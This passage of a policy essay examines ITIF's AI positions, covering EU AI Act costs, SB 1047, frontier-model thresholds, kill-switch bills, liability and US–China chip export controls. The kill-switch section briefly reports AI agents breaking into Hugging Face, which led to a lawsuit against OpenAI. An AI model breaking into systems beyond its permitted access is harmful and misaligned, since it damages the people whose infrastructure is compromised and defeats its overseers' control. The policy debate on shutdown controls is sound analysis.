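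Mueller defended the estimate when the Commission made the same objections. He told Tech Monitor that up to 35 percent of the European economy lay in sectors the Act classed as high-risk, and that vague definitions would probably raise the share. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular applications within a sector. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. But even Mueller's 35 percent would give a total of about €11 billion, roughly a third of the published figure.

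The Center's claim about small companies was better supported. Its €400,000 figure appears to combine the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, with €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company that already has such a system would pay much less, and the Commission called the full amount "truly exceptional". Mueller replied that this would favour established firms over new ones. CEPS agreed that the costs were significant for small businesses without an existing system.

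*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) also found that the Center had wrongly treated the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study as one source, although the Commission had deliberately left out some of the study's costs. The Center's next report on the Act, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), objected instead that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate much ordinary software. That may be a good reason to narrow the definition, but it does not fix the problems with the €31 billion estimate.

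Actual spending cannot settle the dispute yet, because the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported that the European Parliament and Council wanted to postpone them to December 2027 or August 2028. Since the law is not retroactive, some sensitive systems could escape it permanently. In June, Parliament adopted the package containing the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, shares ITIF's view that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

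### California and preemption

ITIF's main early target in the United States was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, Castro called the veto "the right decision" in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024). He argued that the safety measures were not based on evidence and that the bill could have badly damaged California's technology sector.

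Aguirre (2024), of the Future of Life Institute, said the bill would only have held the largest companies to safety tests they had already promised to perform. If so, the tests should have added little cost, though companies would still have faced penalties and paperwork. Newsom vetoed the bill but did not endorse ITIF's preference for waiting. In his veto message, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he said "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

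California later enacted SB 53, and New York and Illinois also passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. ITIF worries that state rules will diverge. Omaar and Castro favour preemption on data breaches, meaning that federal law would override state law. All fifty states have their own breach laws, with different deadlines and officials to notify, and a company that loses customers' data has to work through them all. Omaar and Castro also want a national privacy law to override state laws.

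In both cases, a national rule would replace the state ones. Overriding state AI laws is riskier if Congress doesn't replace them with something equally strong. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 that combined preemption with federal AI governance measures. ITIF has asked Congress for a common definition of frontier models.

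### Which models count as frontier models?

Michelle Lopes Maldonado made that request in August 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The three state laws count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

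Maldonado objects that training computation is a poor measure of danger. No model on the market had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can build a small model that reproduces much of a large one's ability, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer a question. A fixed threshold could therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

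Maldonado wants the federal AI standards centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies. The article cites the EU's AI Act as a partial example, because the Act compares AI models with the most advanced ones and lets the European Commission change the threshold.

The criticism of a fixed threshold is persuasive, but the number of models overstates the burden, because one company can release many models and California's revenue test spares smaller developers the strictest duties. That exemption is in tension with Castro's principle of treating firms equally. Maldonado's alternative, a law based on capabilities, could apply before release only if models were tested by then. A regulator can learn how much computation a company plans to use before training begins,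 but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do.

### Kill switches

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several politicians proposed making AI companies keep a way to shut down their systems on government orders. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that month. A similar bill from Senator John Kennedy failed on the Senate floor in September, and Newsom asked California officials for safety recommendations that included a kill switch.

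In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, David Kertai opposes a kill switch mandate. He argues that hackers could attack the mechanism or forge a shutdown order, and that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no way to stop other people's copies. A shutdown also does nothing about systems that AI agents have already entered. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI still had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised infrastructure. Kertai adds that foreign customers lose confidence in American AI if Washington can cut off their access, as it did when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to two models.

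He prefers more selective controls. An operator might end one agent's session, cut its network access or cancel its permissions, while leaving the underlying model available to everyone else. Companies could also build systems that stop unless someone periodically renews their authorisation.

These are good reasons for careful design, and Kertai accepts that an emergency shutdown could sometimes be useful. But companies already have tools to shut down their own services, so hackers have a target with or without a mandate. The proposals would mainly add a government power to order a shutdown when a company is slow or unwilling to act. Selective controls do not give the government that power if the company alone decides when to use them.

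### Pauses and the two coalitions in Congress

ITIF most firmly opposes proposals to stop AI development itself. In the Center for Data Innovation's September 2026 article on safer AI, Castro argued that greater capability can make a system better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints. Holding capability back could therefore sacrifice some safety as well as some progress. That is possible, but a pause could still help if capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, which was the AI executives' reason for wanting to slow down.

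Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in November, described two alliances that might form in Congress. One would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. He expected it to favour pauses, moratoriums on building data centres, heavy taxes on AI companies and broad regulation, including of model safety. He thought some of these ideas addressed legitimate concerns but that together they would hold back American companies.

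The other would bring together members of both parties who want faster adoption of AI in health care, education and transport. Castro's programme for them would make data centres pay a fair share of electricity costs, set environmental performance standards, and coordinate investment in robotics. He would also spend more federal money on safety research and support the standards centre at NIST. This programme gives government a larger role than deregulation would, but it places no specific safety duties on frontier developers. Castro also assigns broad safety rules to the populist camp, which leaves little room for politicians who want both rapid adoption and binding tests.

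ITIF also wants the government to work with frontier AI laboratories on cyber defence. In 2024 Omaar and Castro stressed that many attacks still needed human labour, but they also asked Congress to fund a centre to build AI tools for defenders. By September 2026 frontier models had shown that they could find and exploit weaknesses, and Castro thought this made a national initiative urgent. ITIF's emphasis changed with the evidence, as it thinks policy should.

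### Is it enough to act after harm?

The general position, as Mueller stated it in his exchange with the Commission, is that existing law already covers discrimination and abuse of market power, and that if it proves inadequate for AI, legislators "should respond on the basis of evidence".

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early example of enforcement after an incident. The state sued on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Even before a verdict, the prospect of such suits gives other developers a reason to take more care. If California wins, ITIF can fairly say that a court dealt with the problem without a licensing system.

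But this method works only if there is time to remedy the harm. Omaar and Castro recognise this problem in elections, warning that a campaign could release a fake a few days before the vote and face no consequences until afterwards. Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

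ITIF has a better answer to biological weapons than waiting. Omaar and Castro argue that a chatbot mostly repeats information people can find elsewhere, and that making a pathogen still takes materials and laboratory skill. They propose that laboratories running experiments for remote customers check who is ordering the work and what it is for. These checks would happen in advance, at the stage where someone could make a physical pathogen. They would protect people less if later models could supply more of the missing skill, or if someone had a private laboratory.

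These limits are the case for testing models before release, when a developer can still withhold a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability. But good tests may not exist, a serious difficulty that Omaar and Castro raise. In 2024 they found little progress on evaluating AI tools for biological design. A weak test could block useful products or give false reassurance. They therefore wanted federal agencies to develop tests before anyone wrote rules that relied on them.

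By early December 2026 Congress had three major AI proposals, none of them law, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
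- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

All three conflict with ITIF's preference for regulating by sector. The liability clause is closer to ITIF's position, but the bill targets developers, while Mueller wanted the law to hold operators accountable for the results of their AI systems.

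Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that time. If Congress waited for clear evidence of harm before passing such a law, it would then be regulating much more capable systems than the ones that had caused the harm.

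## What does ITIF say about AI competition between the United States and China?

Atkinson believes that China's government is trying to take over the world's advanced industries. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) found that most Chinese firms were less innovative than the Western leaders but were catching up, in many cases extremely fast. Research Money's *China has become a global innovator that threatens to eclipse the U.S* quoted Atkinson crediting the Communist Party's "determined effort to dominate global markets".

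ITIF objects mainly to China's subsidies. China set up national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. Its government venture funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. ITIF also objects to market barriers. In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019) wrote that China succeeded in the internet economy partly by shutting out American companies, and Fortune (2024) described rules that push state bodies to give up foreign technology. ITIF also accuses China of making foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to Chinese customers.

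Competition with China is one of ITIF's main reasons for not slowing AI down. Its 2019 report on precaution listed ten harms, the last of which was weaker competitiveness and national security. Castro and McLaughlin argued that slow adoption handicaps a country's companies abroad. They added that if the United States finished behind China, it would have less influence over how AI develops and a weaker defence industry. They wrote two sentences on this, but the Center for Data Innovation tried to measure the race in more detail that August.

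### Scoring the race

Castro and colleagues compared China, the European Union and the United States on 30 indicators worth 100 points in all. For most indicators, they divided the points in proportion to each region's share of the combined total. For example, China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States had 116 and the EU had 92. China had 51 percent of the three regions' machines, so it received about one of the two points available.

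| Category (2019) | Points available | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Company development | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |

Castro and McLaughlin (2021), in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, updated half the indicators and added one. The totals barely changed, with 44.6 for the United States, 32.0 for China and 23.3 for the EU. China had gained on the United States in more than half of the updated indicators, but the United States did very well on some heavily weighted indicators, such as venture capital. American AI firms raised $14.3 billion in 2019, compared with $5.6 billion for Chinese firms. Adjusting for the size of the workforce put China last, with 17.8 points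 to the United States' 58.0. That adjustment is of little use for judging strategic rivalry, because the cost of training a powerful model does not depend on how many workers a country has.

The weights are the researchers' own judgments, and some look odd now. Broadband subscriptions and mobile payments, which stood in for the supply of data, were worth seven points, nearly as many as the whole hardware category. China got 4.8 of those points and the United States 0.9, yet neither measure has much to do with the language models that now lead the field. Another five points went to the regions with the lowest regulatory barriers to using data. Here ITIF assumes that lighter rules make a country better at AI, which is part of what it is trying to show, though removing this indicator would not change the order. More importantly, no indicator measured how capable each region's best AI systems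 were.

### How close is China?

Omaar's ITIF study, *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), did compare models. It combined case studies of two Chinese start-ups, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, with expert interviews and data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. Unlike the Center, it did not give a weighted score.

China was ahead on most measures of quantity. Its organisations filed about four times as many AI patents as American organisations did in 2022, and the share of the world's top AI researchers who came from China rose from 29 to 47 percent between 2019 and 2022. The United States was ahead on most measures of quality. Inventors sought protection abroad for only 4 percent of AI patents first filed in China, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. American organisations also produced 61 notable machine learning models in 2023, while Chinese organisations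 produced 15.

To compare the models themselves, Omaar used SuperCLUE, a test of Chinese-language ability. In April 2024 the best American model scored 79 and the best Chinese model scored 73. By June the scores were 81 and 77. Omaar concluded that it was probably only a matter of time before China caught up. Two rounds of one test are weak evidence of a trend, and a test in Chinese probably favors Chinese models.

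China has kept up its pace since then, but in late 2026 the strongest public models are still American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, pointed out that new Chinese models had been downloaded more than those of any other country in the year after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Downloads show that developers like models they can run themselves, but they are weak evidence of which country has the most capable system.

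### Which chip controls does ITIF support?

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. ITIF supports some of these controls. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) agreed that American firms should not sell advanced AI technology to the Chinese military. It also praised the Biden administration for persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

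ITIF opposes broad limits on selling the chips themselves. It objected to a January 2025 rule, later dropped by the Trump administration, that would have capped sales to 120 countries, including Israel and India. It also objected when the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion. In ITIF's *Allowing Nvidia’s H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the Center welcomed the administration's decision in July to reverse the block.

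ITIF, whose supporters include Nvidia, Intel and other chipmakers, makes two arguments about this competition. The first is that chipmakers need foreign sales to fund research. A new chip costs a great deal to design however many the company sells, so ITIF (2023) called access to world markets "existential" for such industries. Lost sales leave less money for the next generation of chips, while Chinese competitors gain the scale to cut their prices.

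The second argument is that controls push China to build substitutes. Castro wrote in June 2026 that five years earlier, Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market and Chinese developers wrote their software for its platform. They now increasingly design for Chinese hardware, especially Huawei's. In *Backfire*, Balbontin (2025) argued that Huawei had become more innovative than it was before Washington tried to cut off its supply chain. Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use weaker chips, but he expects them to produce a stronger competitor in the long term.

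### What would a full cut-off cost?

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the policy analyst Trelysa Long, estimates what would happen if American firms lost all their chip sales to China. The calculation has three steps:

1. The world bought $630.5 billion of chips in 2024. China accounted for 24 percent of that, or $151.3 billion.
2. American firms supplied 50.7 percent of China's demand, so a full cut-off would cost them about $77 billion a year.
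3. They spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development. If that share stayed the same, they would spend about $14 billion less, a cut of roughly 24 percent from the $56.2 billion they spent in 2024.

Long says this scenario is hypothetical. It covers every kind of chip, including the memory in phones and the sensors in cars, while Washington has mainly restricted advanced chips. Long's mildest scenario, in which American firms lose 10 percent of their Chinese revenue, is closer to a targeted policy. In that scenario, their research spending falls by about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 percent.

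Even that may be too high for AI chips, because Long assumes that firms do not replace the lost sales. If factories are at full capacity, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China can go to an American customer instead. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examined the reverse case, whether production for China would divert chips from American buyers. But Long may understate the damage by holding the research share constant, since companies often cut it when revenue falls.

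The model gives less support to ITIF's second argument, because it shows America's allies gaining far more than China. Long divides the lost sales among other countries according to their existing shares of the world market, so Chinese firms pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while firms in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the EU gain $62 billion. Five years later, China's share of world chip sales is 7.5 percent, compared with 6.3 percent without the cut-off. Beijing would probably steer more of the business to its own companies than the model assumes.

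### The case for keeping the controls

Supporters of the controls say that China is short of computing power and that Huawei cannot make up the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very generous. On that assumption, Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's total would grow faster. The Foundation for American Innovation put Huawei's 2026 production of its newest chip at less than 1 percent of the output of American-designed chips, adjusted for quality.

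In 2025, ITIF stressed that analysts expected Huawei's next chip to match Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Even if that is true of each chip, China can still have far too few of them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck. Omaar's study also cited a survey of 20 Chinese language models, which found that developers had built 17 of them with Nvidia chips.

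The claim that controls caused China's drive for substitutes is only partly right. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, reducing dependence on foreign chip suppliers was official Chinese policy before the first of the modern controls in April 2018. Washington has since approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H20, but Brookings reported that Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Castro attributes this resistance to the controls. The controls probably did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. But if the Communist Party is as determined to dominate advanced industries as Atkinson says, it would want to replace American chips whatever Washington did.

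Smuggling has also weakened the controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, and *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that the company had complied with the rules, but he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

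Leaks in export controls can be a reason to drop them or to enforce them better. In 2024 Omaar pointed out that Chinese companies were getting round the controls by renting American chips through cloud services. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access in November 2026, and Kurland (2026) discussed it in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. A bill in the Senate's defence package would make companies track their AI chips abroad, according to a report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race.

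ITIF also prefers enforcement to new limits. After reports of an alleged Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Huang, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) called for targeted enforcement and warned that sweeping restrictions could help Chinese chipmakers.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks controls can slow China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home. ITIF also wants that investment and has proposed tripling the research tax credit. If the contest lasts for decades, Castro is right to worry about the competitor that export controls may create. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, at the center of the debate. If recursive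 self-improvement is close, a delay of two or three years could cover the period that matters most.

### Does rivalry rule out slowing down?

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If it stopped developing frontier models for a year and China continued at the same speed, China would end up six months ahead. That is a good argument against a long pause by one country. It is a much weaker argument against a month-long safety test, and it doesn't apply to a pause that both countries keep, because the United States would still be six months ahead afterward.

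ITIF's tenth cost is also mostly about adoption, which Congress could encourage in hospitals and factories while restricting the most powerful new models. Omaar reported that Chinese companies need government approval before they release a chatbot, and that regulators had approved at least 117 generative AI products by March 2024. This approval is partly a form of censorship, and Chinese firms might have moved faster without it. Still, they were closing the gap with American firms under the kind of licensing system that ITIF says would make America lose.

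Racing can also make AI more dangerous. Fear of falling behind discourages a company from stopping alone, and it also gives rival countries a reason to test less, particularly when the race is close. If the result is a system that nobody can control, it will matter little which country built it. A longer American lead would leave more time for caution, so someone who wants AI to slow down might support strict chip controls. ITIF opposes slowing AI down, and it also opposes strict chip controls because it expects broad controls to shorten the lead in the end.

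An agreement between the two governments could remove some of this pressure if each could check that the other was complying. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor how operators use them. Judging by the smuggling figures, a full count would be difficult, and better training methods could let a government break the agreement with fewer chips.

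ITIF's account of China suggests a further objection, that the United States could not rely on China's word. Omaar found that under Xi Jinping the country discloses much less about its industrial and technological capabilities than it used to. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a large secret programme. But in 1987 it accepted American inspectors at its missile sites, although the two countries were still rivals.
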